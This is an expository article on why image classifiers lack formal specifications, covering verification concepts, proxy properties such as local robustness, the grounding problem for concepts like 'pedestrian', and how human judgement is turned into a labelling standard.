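# Specifying Image Classifiers When the Target Is Human Perception

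## What a formal specification is and how a classifier is checked against one

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label, such as "dog", "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers require. Such a proof needs a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. For most classifiers, the requirement fits in one English sentence (give the label that a person would give), but nobody has been able to express it mathematically.

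Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and always returns the right number. Turing could prove this because the factorial has a mathematical definition, independent of the routine, that he could compare the routine with. There is no such definition of what an image classifier should output.

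### The classifier as a function

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and usually three per pixel for a colour one. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture is 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier is a function f that assigns one label to every such list x.

Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. At each step the program multiplies some numbers by constants called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as max(0, z), to the sum z. The last step produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

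To set the network's weights, engineers collect pictures x₁, …, xₘ with the correct labels y₁, …, yₘ and pick a loss function, which measures how badly the network's output misses a label. An optimisation program then searches for weights that make the average loss over the m examples small. After training, the weights are fixed, so f is an ordinary function that always gives the same picture the same label. This makes it possible to prove things about f.

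A specification is valuable for safety because it constrains a whole, possibly infinite, set of cases at once, including those that nobody thought to photograph. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reject treating labelled examples as the specification, because a training set is finite and nothing guarantees that it represents the images a car will encounter.

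### An emergency brake with a camera

In an automatic emergency braking system, for example, a camera at the front of a car sends pictures to a network that classifies what is ahead, and a controller then determines whether to brake. Braking changes the car's position and therefore the next picture.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a brake of this kind for a simulator and published its requirements in full (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). When the radar in their system, SMIRK, detects an object ahead, the software computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a network examines the camera image where the radar found the object. The car brakes with full force if the network detects a pedestrian and a separate check does not reject the image as unlike the training data.

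The top requirement is that the car shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If the network misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, but if it falsely detects one, the car brakes hard and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A network that always outputs "pedestrian" is therefore not a safe fallback.

Borg and colleagues then broke the requirement down into numerical targets. Within 80 metres the network must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, and within 50 metres it may miss at most 7% of them. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. These targets are clear and useful, but none of them defines what a pedestrian is. This does no harm in a simulator, because the software records where it put each pedestrian. With images from a real road, a person has to look and decide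 whether a pedestrian is there.

### System, environment and property

A verification tool needs three inputs, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, label S, E and Φ:

- S, a model of the system;
- E, a model of the environment in which the system operates;
- Φ, the property that the system must have in that environment.

The tool returns yes or no. It may include a proof with a yes, and it typically includes a counterexample with a no, which is a specific run of the system that violates Φ.

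For the emergency brake, S consists of the network, the controller and the car, and Φ might be that the moving car keeps a minimum distance from every other object. E, the environment, is the easiest of the three to overlook, but without assumptions about it almost any useful property is false, because no brake can save a pedestrian who jumps out half a metre in front of the bumper. SMIRK's assumptions are severe: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h or stands still.

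When the system is a network on its own, E shrinks to a condition on the input. Computer scientists call this the precondition, and they call the condition that the output must then meet the postcondition. Writing P for the first and Q for the second, the specification reads:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

A counterexample is any x that satisfies P and makes Q false. Albarghouthi uses the tiny network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) as an illustration. If the precondition is that x lies between −1 and 1, the postcondition f(x) ≤ 3 holds, but f(x) ≤ 2.5 does not, because x = 1 is a counterexample with f(1) = 3.

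Sorting shows how good a specification can be. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of numbers, and the postcondition takes two lines:

1. Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
2. Every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

These lines apply to lists of any length and allow exactly one correct output for each input, without describing how the routine works. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that even a neural network trained to sort can be held to a specification of this traditional kind. The difficulty of specification therefore comes from the task, whatever kind of program performs it.

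The function that Salay and Czarnecki call *Pedestrian* takes an array of pixels and returns yes or no. Its precondition could be that the array came from the car's camera. Its postcondition would be that the answer is yes exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian, but nobody can define "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Salay and Czarnecki contrast this with the requirement to detect all obstacles within ten metres, which they argue engineers can state precisely and meet with range sensors and conventional programming. That requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and one of them is a person.

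### Testing and proof

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Testing the tiny network at −1, 0 and 1 gives outputs of 0, 1 and 3, but doesn't prove that the output at x = 0.37 is also at most 3. Verification covers all the inputs together, even when there are infinitely many. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so max(0, 2x + 1) lies between 0 and 3.

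With 256 levels of grey, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST-sized pictures, a number with almost 1,900 digits, so any test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Many verification tools push ranges through a network layer by layer, much as just shown. Simple ranges do not record how numbers depend on one another. If x lies between −1 and 1, range arithmetic places x − x between −2 and 2, although the true value is always 0. These overestimates add up over many layers, until the tool cannot prove a true property. A common remedy is to split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, which takes more time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that verification is NP-complete for the usual kinds of network and property, so no known method is fast in every case.

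In practice, a tool may also fail to reach an answer. In the annual competition for these tools, each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and none if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong result. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems, including some on classifiers of photographs and traffic signs. One of the image networks, VGGNet16, has 138 million weights.

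A proof of this kind is about a mathematical model of the network. Many tools assume exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can appear or vanish depending on how the numbers are rounded. Their 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly. The rules allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the output condition, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance cannot overturn another tool's proof.

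These tools all take the property, expressed as P and Q, as given. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who hold that specification is harder than verification.

### The human reference

There is a way to write the missing postcondition, at the price of naming something that nobody can compute. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a function O, which they call a labelling oracle. It gives every possible picture its true label, or a special value ⊥ if the picture has none. For digits, O stands for people who sort any image whatever into "0" to "9" or "garbage". A plainer name for O is the human reference: the function that gives each image the label people would give it, or "no label" where they would give none. The ideal requirement on a classifier is then

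f(x) = O(x) for every image x with O(x) ≠ ⊥.

In verification terms, the precondition is that people can label x, and the postcondition is that f returns their label. For the emergency brake, O returns yes or no for each camera frame that people can label, and might return ⊥ for a frame too smeared with mud to label.

This is a very strong requirement. Tramèr and colleagues stress that it covers typical pictures as well as rare ones, ones unlike anything in the training data, and ones that an attacker has altered. It is weaker than it may look in one respect, because f may return anything on images that people cannot label. As Albarghouthi remarks, most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and nobody cares how a classifier labels them.

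The formula has the form of a formal specification, but a verification tool cannot use it because evaluating O on a picture requires showing the picture to people. This gives one value of O at a time, and the training labels are a finite sample of these values.

### Complete, partial and proxy specifications

Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input. The two lines on sorting form a complete specification. Deleting the second line leaves a partial specification, which constrains only some inputs or some aspects of the output. A routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

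Partial specifications can still be worth proving. A well-known example involves a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid others. It scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. One property, as Albarghouthi presents it, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own is fast. This property covers only a small region of the inputs. Experts could write it because the inputs are distances, speeds and angles, which already have a meaning before the network processes them.

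For a pedestrian classifier, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that moving the content of a picture one pixel to the right should not change the answer. This requirement is exact and checkable, although it needs care at the edge of the frame, where a shift can push a pedestrian out of view. But a network that answers "no" to every picture satisfies it. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) defines partial specifications as necessary conditions for correctness, so a violation reveals a fault, but a proof that a network satisfies one rules out only that kind of fault.

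A proxy specification is a checkable property used in place of agreement with people, in the hope that a classifier with the property will also agree with them. Local robustness is by far the most common. It requires the label to stay the same for every image within a set distance of a given image. Tramèr and colleagues say it is popular because O is hard to work with directly. Using local robustness as a proxy assumes that no change within the set distance would alter the label people give. If some change would, a classifier with the property must mislabel at least one image.

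Even where it holds, robustness is not the same as correctness. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools check whether two networks that label small photographs keep the same label when each number in the image changes by at most 1/255. The networks label about 60% and 62% of unaltered photographs correctly. A tool can still produce a valid proof for one photograph, but that proof does not apply to the photographs that the network gets wrong.

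Local robustness is one of several replacements for the ideal requirement. The most direct approach is to keep O and consult people, which requires deciding whose judgement counts and under what viewing conditions. With a sample of pictures that people have labelled, engineers can use statistics to bound the disagreement rate, which is the probability that f and O differ on a picture from a stated distribution. They can also attach statistical guarantees to single predictions by having the classifier return a set of labels or abstain. Experiments can measure how much visual change people tolerate before their recognition suffers, and engineers can require a network to tolerate as much. Other approaches build the specification from a simulator or a second trained network. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a network trained to recognise stop signs,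 so that nobody has to define a stop sign in logic. Engineers can also leave perception unspecified and write the requirement for the whole car, in terms of distances and speeds. Regulators already have to approve cars and medical devices, and they mostly write their comparisons with human performance in words.

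## Why nobody can write down what people see

The human reference O gives each image the label that people would give it, so its definition mentions people. A verification tool needs a definition that mentions only pixel values. The usual argument that nobody can supply one makes three claims:

1. People apply concepts such as "pedestrian" reliably without having a definition.
2. Every attempted definition uses further concepts, such as "leg" or "standing", which have no definition in terms of pixels either.
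3. If a complete definition existed, engineers could run it as a program and would have no need to train a network.

This is a good argument, although it falls short of a proof, and the claim about running a definition as a program needs repair.

### Recognising pedestrians without a definition

Drivers can recognise a pedestrian they have never seen, in any clothes and from any angle, but few could define "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki point out that someone inspecting a pedestrian classifier can spot bad logic without a specification, because everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians. They also cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part, so examples have to supply the rest.

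Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do, call such concepts hard to specify. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, use the term for a concept that has no agreed definition because its instances differ so much, even though people recognise them by intuition. They mention a requirement that a car locate a pedestrian to within 0.5 metres, which gives an exact distance but still depends on what counts as a pedestrian.

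People disagree about some cases, but the argument depends only on their applying the concept reliably in the clear ones. Barzamini and colleagues ask whether somebody riding, carrying or standing on a bike is a pedestrian, and they expect the answer to vary from person to person. A traffic authority can settle such cases, for instance by ruling that people who push a bike count and people who ride one don't. Somebody still has to tell from the picture whether the person is pushing or riding. People can usually do that at a glance, but the ruling doesn't help a program do it.

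### The grounding problem

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries to specify "pedestrian" using dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" then needs a definition, and the dictionary refers the reader to "human". Each definition introduces another term that needs defining, so the process never ends.

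Salay and Czarnecki try logic. They propose a sufficient condition, meaning one that only pedestrians satisfy, though some pedestrians may not. It describes an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Their formula for a picture I is:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I : Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

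The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". A proof tool could derive from this formula that anything satisfying it has two different legs. The formula omits the standing posture, however, and doesn't require the head to be attached to the body. To evaluate Ped1 on an array of pixels, the tool also needs a definition of Leg, and a leg is no easier to define in pixels than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They relate it to the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, which is about how symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

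The white paper notes that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. A definition becomes usable when its chain of terms ends in something the program can compute. The definition of sorting ends in comparing and counting numbers, and the properties of the aircraft network end in distances and speeds. A pedestrian classifier receives only brightness values, and nobody knows how to define "leg" in terms of them.

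Naming a perceptual task in a specification can easily hide the fact that nobody has defined it. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a scheme by the requirements engineers Zave and Jackson, D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the assumptions D about the world hold and the machine meets its specification S, then the requirement R holds. In an example about a car that brakes at pedestrian crossings, the perception component has the goal "Always[DetectPedestrianCrossing]" and the braking component has to brake whenever there is a crossing, so the car brakes at crossings. However, "DetectPedestrianCrossing" is only a label for the hard part, and the deduction would work equally well if the label were "X".

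Geometric definitions come somewhat closer than logical ones to specifying what people see. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame, which a program can match against pixels. They cite Deformable Part Models, which represent an object as parts with flexible connections and which researchers have used successfully to detect pedestrians. But engineers train these models partly on labelled pictures, so the definition still depends on examples.

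### Would a definition make learning unnecessary?

According to *Symbolic Computation in Software Science* (2021), machine learning is used when no specification "in general terms" is available. Salay and Czarnecki give car makers a similar rule. Before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers must assess whether conventional programming could meet it acceptably, and must use conventional programming if so. The rationale is that a complete specification makes conventional programming possible.

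This is too strong as a general claim about specifications. In 1989 Hayes and Jones argued that specifications should not have to be runnable, because that limits what people can express in them. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied by turning their examples into running programs. His sorting program tries one reordering of the input after another until it finds one that is in order. Twenty different numbers have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so the program is correct but useless for long lists. For the greatest common divisor, Fuchs had to add that a divisor cannot be larger than the number it divides, because otherwise the search for a larger common divisor would never end.

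Some exact specifications don't help the programmer write the program. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) presents a specification for a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. Either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" must be correct, but the programmer can't work out which from the specification.

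Engineers also train networks for problems they can describe exactly. *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems* (2018) distinguishes a model deficit, where no mathematical model of the problem exists, from an algorithm deficit, where a model may exist but a good enough algorithm does not. Machine learning can help with either, so the use of trained pedestrian classifiers is weak evidence that "pedestrian" has no definition.

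For classifiers, though, something close to the original claim is true. If a computer could quickly check a picture and a proposed label against a definition, that definition would already be a working classifier. Fuchs's sorting program is slow because a list has so many possible orderings, but a pedestrian classifier has only two possible outputs. A program could check "yes" against the definition and return "no" if the check failed. With a thousand labels, it would need at most a thousand checks.

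That leaves definitions that are exact but slow to check, and nobody has one of those for "pedestrian" either. One candidate is "some arrangement of objects that includes a person on foot would produce this picture", but searching through all arrangements is hopeless, and the definition still needs an exact model of a person. An emergency brake couldn't use a slow definition, because it has to decide in a fraction of a second. But a slow definition could be very useful for verification, because engineers could run it for a week on difficult images without asking anyone to look at them.

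### In what sense it is impossible

Seshia and colleagues write that specifying a learned component is hard, and "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test". A machine passes a Turing test if a judge who exchanges messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. Success therefore depends on human judgment, as it does when a classifier has to label pictures the way people would. Seshia and colleagues offer no proof, and they recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead. In slides titled *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Seshia still lists "How do you specify 'a car'?" as an open challenge. Berry (2021), in *RE for AI*, reports that AI people shrugged when asked how to write a specification that could be used to decide whether an AI does its task correctly.

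A complete specification does exist as a mathematical object. There are only finitely many pictures of a given size, so if we fix whose judgement counts and assume those people's answers are stable, O is a finite table with one row per picture. For MNIST-sized pictures, the table has 256⁷⁸⁴ rows, which is too many for people ever to fill in.

It is an open question whether a much shorter description could replace the table without referring to people. The failures of the dictionary and of logic are evidence that people cannot write such a description by hand, but one could still exist. Trained networks suggest that short descriptions can at least come close. Even VGGNet16, with 138 million weights, is tiny compared with a table of 256⁷⁸⁴ entries.

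### Why the trained network is not the specification

A trained network is an exact formal object, so it is tempting to call it the missing definition. Salay and Czarnecki are willing to accept unconventional kinds of specification, but they set four minimum conditions:

- Abstraction: it covers a large, possibly infinite, set of cases.
- Formal meaning: it is exact about which cases belong to the set.
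- Interpretability: a person who studies it can grasp the limits of the set, and so can be confident about what is in it.
- Reasoning: software can query it and draw inferences from it.

A network easily meets the conditions on abstraction and formal meaning, since it gives every possible picture a definite label. It partly meets the condition on reasoning, because people can use verification tools to answer questions about it when the tools don't run out of time. It fails the condition on interpretability, because nobody can read 138 million weights and tell whether the pictures it labels "pedestrian" include people in wheelchairs.

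This failure defeats the purpose of a specification, which is to let people check that the written requirement matches what they want. Anyone can read the two lines about sorting and agree that they define sorting correctly. With a network, people can only test it by trying pictures and looking at the answers. Verifying the network against itself doesn't help, since that only proves that f(x) = f(x). Verifying it against a second network proves that the two agree, mistakes included, although this can be useful when the second network recognises a single simple concept.

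*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* suggests another way to distinguish specifications from code: a specification corresponds to a set of acceptable programs, and code is one member of that set. This distinction is sensible for most software, but it doesn't settle whether a network can serve as a specification. A complete specification also fixes one output for each input, and many different programs could compute the same outputs as a given network. The network would be acceptable as a specification if people could tell that its outputs were right.

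The white paper argues that the training dataset must count as part of the specification, because in some cases data may be the only way to specify what the system should do. People can read a dataset one picture at a time, but it covers only the pictures it contains, so it fails the condition on abstraction. It can also leave people out by accident. Barzamini and colleagues examined five widely used datasets of pedestrians and other people and found no wheelchairs in four of them. If those four were specifications, they would contain no requirement about wheelchair users, although probably nobody decided to leave wheelchair users out.

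### What can still be said about pedestrians

Engineers can write partial specifications of "pedestrian", and some of these avoid the grounding problem by using other sensors. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had put the limit at 9 feet. The limit applies to the object, and a camera only records how many pixels tall the object appears. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance d appears h = F·H/d pixels tall, where F is a constant of the camera. If F is 1,000, a figure 61 pixels tall could be a 2.44-metre object 40 metres away or a 1.22-metre child 20 metres away. With a radar or laser measurement of d, the requirement becomes exact:

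if the classifier answers "yes" for an object that appears h pixels tall at distance d, then h·d/F < 2.44 metres.

A car can check the 8-foot height limit for pedestrians while driving and discard detections that exceed it. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest using the limit as a fallback. When the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as one if it is under 8 feet tall. They say only that taller objects are "with high likelihood" not pedestrians, and they are right to hedge because a tall parent with a child on their shoulders can exceed the limit.

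Other conditions concern location. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be within some number of metres of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. A map and a range sensor can supply the distance to the road. The shop-window rule brings back the grounding problem, because the program must then recognise a shop window.

Video makes it possible to check whether a classifier's labels stay consistent over time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* describes small functions that developers write to flag likely errors in a model's output, for example when an object's class changes from one frame to the next. A flag is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an error, since someone who gets off a bike may rightly change from cyclist to pedestrian.

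Developers can also require that the classifier's answer stay the same when snow falls or the light changes. This requirement is exact only when someone supplies a function that adds snow to a picture. Salay and Czarnecki point to trained networks that do this, but then the meaning of "snow" also comes from examples.

All of these conditions fail on hard cases. A person in a wheelchair fails Ped1, which matters only if Ped1 is treated as a full definition. A life-size bronze statue on the pavement passes Ped1, and it is also under 8 feet tall, close to the road and the same in every frame. Requiring movement would exclude the statue, but also a person waiting to cross. It would not exclude a passer-by's reflection in a window, which has a human shape and moves like a human. Engineers can add a rule for each exception, but each new rule tends to need a new concept, such as "bronze" or "reflection".

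A worse problem for safety is that the conditions on height, location and continuity only restrict when a classifier may answer "yes" or change its answer. A classifier that always answers "no" therefore satisfies them all, and a car that relied on it would never brake for anyone. Ruling out such a classifier requires a sufficient condition, under which the answer must be "yes". Ped1 is such a condition, but it is the one nobody can evaluate on pixels.

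Some requirements engineers have tried to make the list of conditions longer and more systematic. Rahimi, Guo and colleagues called for a universally accepted benchmark for concepts like "pedestrian", which developers could use to find gaps in their data. Barzamini and colleagues built something similar. They collected 1,207 terms related to "pedestrian" from sources such as digitised books and online dictionaries, kept the most closely related ones, and linked them into a web of simple statements. "Wheelchair" was closely related, but wheelchairs were missing from their training pictures. So they added 608 pictures of people in wheelchairs, retrained a standard object detector, and tested it on 106 new pictures.

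Average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both misses and false detections, rose from 0.249 to 0.934. This overstates how much better the detector became at finding wheelchair users, since it found 87% of them before retraining and 94% afterwards. The test pictures also had a single box around person and chair together, a convention the original detector had never learned, which may account for part of the gain. The web of terms is best seen as a checklist for collecting data. Barzamini and colleagues say that any attempt to evaluate whether it covers every kind of pedestrian would be inconclusive.

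### Is perception a special case?

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, object that missing specifications are nothing fundamentally new. Software engineers routinely work with weak or wrong specifications, and in their view machine learning only pushes this further. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by the formal verification company Galois, supports the claim about software engineers. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, but the resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor captured what they ought to do. Most PDFs in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, after which missing specifications will be the main obstacle for most software.

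Builders of driving systems have a similar problem. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reported difficulty specifying requirements upfront. They often rely instead on scenarios and descriptions of the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

Kästner and colleagues are right that perception is not the only task without a complete specification, but perception lacks one for a different reason. When Galois asks clients whether their system should allow some unusual behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it, and a committee could settle the question by making a decision. People who look at a photograph of a street mostly know straight away whether there is a pedestrian in it. We can collect as many of their answers as we like, but they cannot state the rule behind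 those answers, and a committee cannot simply decide what it is.

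## Human judgement as the standard: which people, which conditions, what counts as a match

The ideal requirement, f(x) = O(x), takes the human reference O as given, but engineers have to construct it by choosing people, showing them pictures under particular conditions, and turning their answers into one label per picture. Different choices give different functions, and a classifier that matches one can fail to match another.

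An experiment with silhouettes illustrates how much people's answers can differ. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses data from ten people who saw 160 black silhouettes of everyday objects for 200 milliseconds each and picked one of 16 names, such as "airplane" or "knife". *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports the scores on 80 of these pictures. The best of the ten people named 84% of the objects correctly and the worst named 59%. Those two people must have given different answers on at least about a quarter of the 80 pictures, and no classifier can agree with both of them on those pictures.

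### From many answers to one label

The simplest way to construct O is to ask one person about each picture, but O then includes that person's mistakes and habits. A majority vote removes many of the mistakes, but it also labels pictures that divide people almost evenly, for which "no label" might be more accurate. Under a unanimity rule, a picture gets a label only if all the judges agree, and otherwise O(x) = ⊥.

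Suppose judges answer independently and can only choose "bird" or "bicycle". The chance that a picture ends up with the label "bird" is then:

| Share of people who see a bird | One judge | Majority of three | All of three | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 73% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 22% | 0.6% |

The number of judges matters as much as the rule. With three judges, a picture that 60% of people see as a bird and 40% see as a bicycle has a 22% chance of passing as an undisputed bird and a 6% chance of passing as an undisputed bicycle. Ten judges almost never agree on such a picture, but they also fail to agree on about two thirds of the pictures that nine in ten people see as birds.

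Engineers can also keep the whole distribution of answers, so that O(x) becomes "60% bird, 40% bicycle". This preserves the most information, but a classifier that returns one label can agree with at most 60% of people on that picture. The requirement would therefore have to apply to the network's scores, and somebody would have to decide how close those scores must be to the human percentages.

Who is qualified to judge depends on the picture. Nearly everyone can recognise a pedestrian, but an X-ray needs a radiologist. Even for everyday pictures, researchers who recruit judges online screen them. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol for measuring whether people notice that somebody has altered a picture. Volunteers must be fluent in English, pass a colour-vision test with five pictures, and then pick out the altered picture in at least five of six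 pairs. Those who pass rate 106 pictures on a scale from −100 (certainly unaltered) to +100 (certainly altered), with six of the pictures included only as attention checks.

Fazlija and colleagues planned to recruit 690 people for each combination of attack and classifier, to get about ten ratings for each of 6,000 pictures. They hoped the results would let later studies use far fewer people. They excluded colour-blind people because such people would probably miss many colour alterations. This makes sense for measuring how visible an alteration is, but colour-blind people also drive, and an O built without them leaves out how they see the road.

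Using the labels that come with a dataset doesn't avoid these decisions. The "correct" name of a silhouette comes from the photograph it was made from, and the ten people gave that name only 72% of the time on average. Athreya and Malladi therefore score models against both the correct name and the most common human answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct name for 84% of the silhouettes and the most common human answer for 76%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the correct name for 76% and the most common human answer for 80%. Which model ranks higher depends on the standard, although with 80 pictures the gaps are only a few pictures each way.

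### A glance or a long look

Much of the research comparing people and networks uses very short viewing times. In the experiments behind a widely used benchmark, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to stop the brain from processing it further. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that people lose fine detail when they see a picture so briefly. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing act roughly like a blur, so participants had less information than the networks, which received every pixel.

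With more time, people make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones become more erratic. According to Wolff and colleagues, lapses of attention and slips of the hand start to cause most of them. People also move their eyes around the picture, so the task becomes partly one of reasoning. A 200-millisecond O and an unlimited-time O can therefore differ on difficult pictures, even if the same people supply both.

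They can also differ on deliberately altered pictures. An adversarial example is a picture with a small change that makes a classifier err, for instance by labelling a school bus as an ostrich. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made such changes using classifiers whose inner workings they knew, and imitated the first stage of human vision. They found that if a change fools many different classifiers, it also influences the answers of people who have little time to look.

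This result casts doubt on local robustness's assumption that a small change never alters the human label. The assumption may hold for people who can study a picture but fail for people who only glimpse it. The result doesn't mean that people start to see ostriches, since a change can influence their choices without having so strong an effect. But a claim that "people are not fooled" is incomplete without a viewing time.

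### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that is the most complete attempt to turn human judgement into a pass-or-fail standard. The goal is a classifier that never makes a confident mistake on any picture, including pictures that an attacker has built from scratch. To make this feasible, the contest uses two labels, "bird" and "bicycle", and excludes every picture whose label people could dispute.

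At least three judges look at each picture. They first say whether it contains a bird, or any depiction of one, and then answer the same question for a bicycle. The possible answers are a definite yes, a definite no, and two unsure ones. A judge should give a definite answer only when confident that no other judge would say the opposite. A picture counts as unambiguous only if all the judges say "definitely yes" to one object and "definitely no" to the other. The largest bird or bicycle must also

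- fill at least half of the picture,
- lie completely inside the frame,
- have nothing in front of it, and
- be real, so no toys, paintings or sculptures (a photorealistic computer rendering is allowed).

This defines O on every possible picture: "bird", "bicycle", or ⊥ for everything else. The classifier may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". A confident mistake is an answer of "bird" where the judges unanimously see a bicycle, or the reverse. The requirement is then:

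for every image x with O(x) ≠ ⊥, f(x) is either O(x) or "abstain".

A classifier that always abstains would meet this requirement, so Brown and colleagues added an eligibility test on a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. They describe its threshold in three ways that are not equivalent: 80% accuracy, abstaining on at most 20% of the pictures, and perfect accuracy on 80% of them. A classifier that never abstains and gets a fifth of the pictures wrong has 80% accuracy and stays within the limit on abstaining, but it makes confident mistakes on ordinary pictures. They probably meant that a classifier could abstain on up to a fifth of the pictures and had to be right on the rest.

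Defenders would publish their classifiers in full, including the code and weights, and attackers could submit any picture they liked. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that human labelling makes it possible to accept arbitrary pictures, instead of only slightly modified test pictures. A single picture that the human labellers unanimously called a bicycle and the classifier called a bird would break a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool, after a review board had re-examined all the attacks. Defenders could appeal if they thought a picture was ambiguous.

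Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two make small changes to pixels, and the third moves and rotates the picture. Brown and colleagues warned that uninteresting defences could pass such a test, and they wrote one themselves. It adds random noise to the picture and rounds the network's output to 0 or 1, which stops both pixel attacks without solving the underlying problem. They therefore wanted a contest in which attackers could adapt to each defence.

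That contest seems never to have started. The project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on the ordinary pictures and under all three attacks. In April 2020, the organisers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the page kept by Ecosyste.ms. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. So nobody has found out whether a classifier could withstand 90 days of unrestricted attacks on even this simple task.

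Ninety days of failed attacks would have shown only that motivated people couldn't find a violation, not that the winner met the requirement for every unambiguous picture. The failed attacks would still be much stronger evidence than a high score on a fixed test set.

The unanimity rule also has a drawback that matters more for a car than for a contest. An emergency brake has to deal with pedestrians who are half hidden behind a parked van, cut off by the edge of the frame, or too far away to fill half the picture. Under the rules for birds and bicycles, O would be ⊥ for all of them, so the requirement would allow the classifier to give any answer. Engineers could relax the rules on size and occlusion, but then the judges would disagree more often.

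### Three meanings of matching

Once engineers have constructed O, they still have to decide what it means for a classifier to match it. People who say that a classifier performs "at human level" may have any of these in mind:

- Equal accuracy: the classifier is right as often as people are.
- Agreement image by image: the classifier gives the human answer on each picture, so the disagreement rate is low.
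- Ignoring the same changes: when a change to a picture leaves the human label the same, it leaves the classifier's label the same too.

Only agreement image by image corresponds directly to f(x) = O(x). Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition. If a person and a classifier each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly, they may make the same ten mistakes, or they may make their mistakes on different pictures and so disagree on 20 of them.

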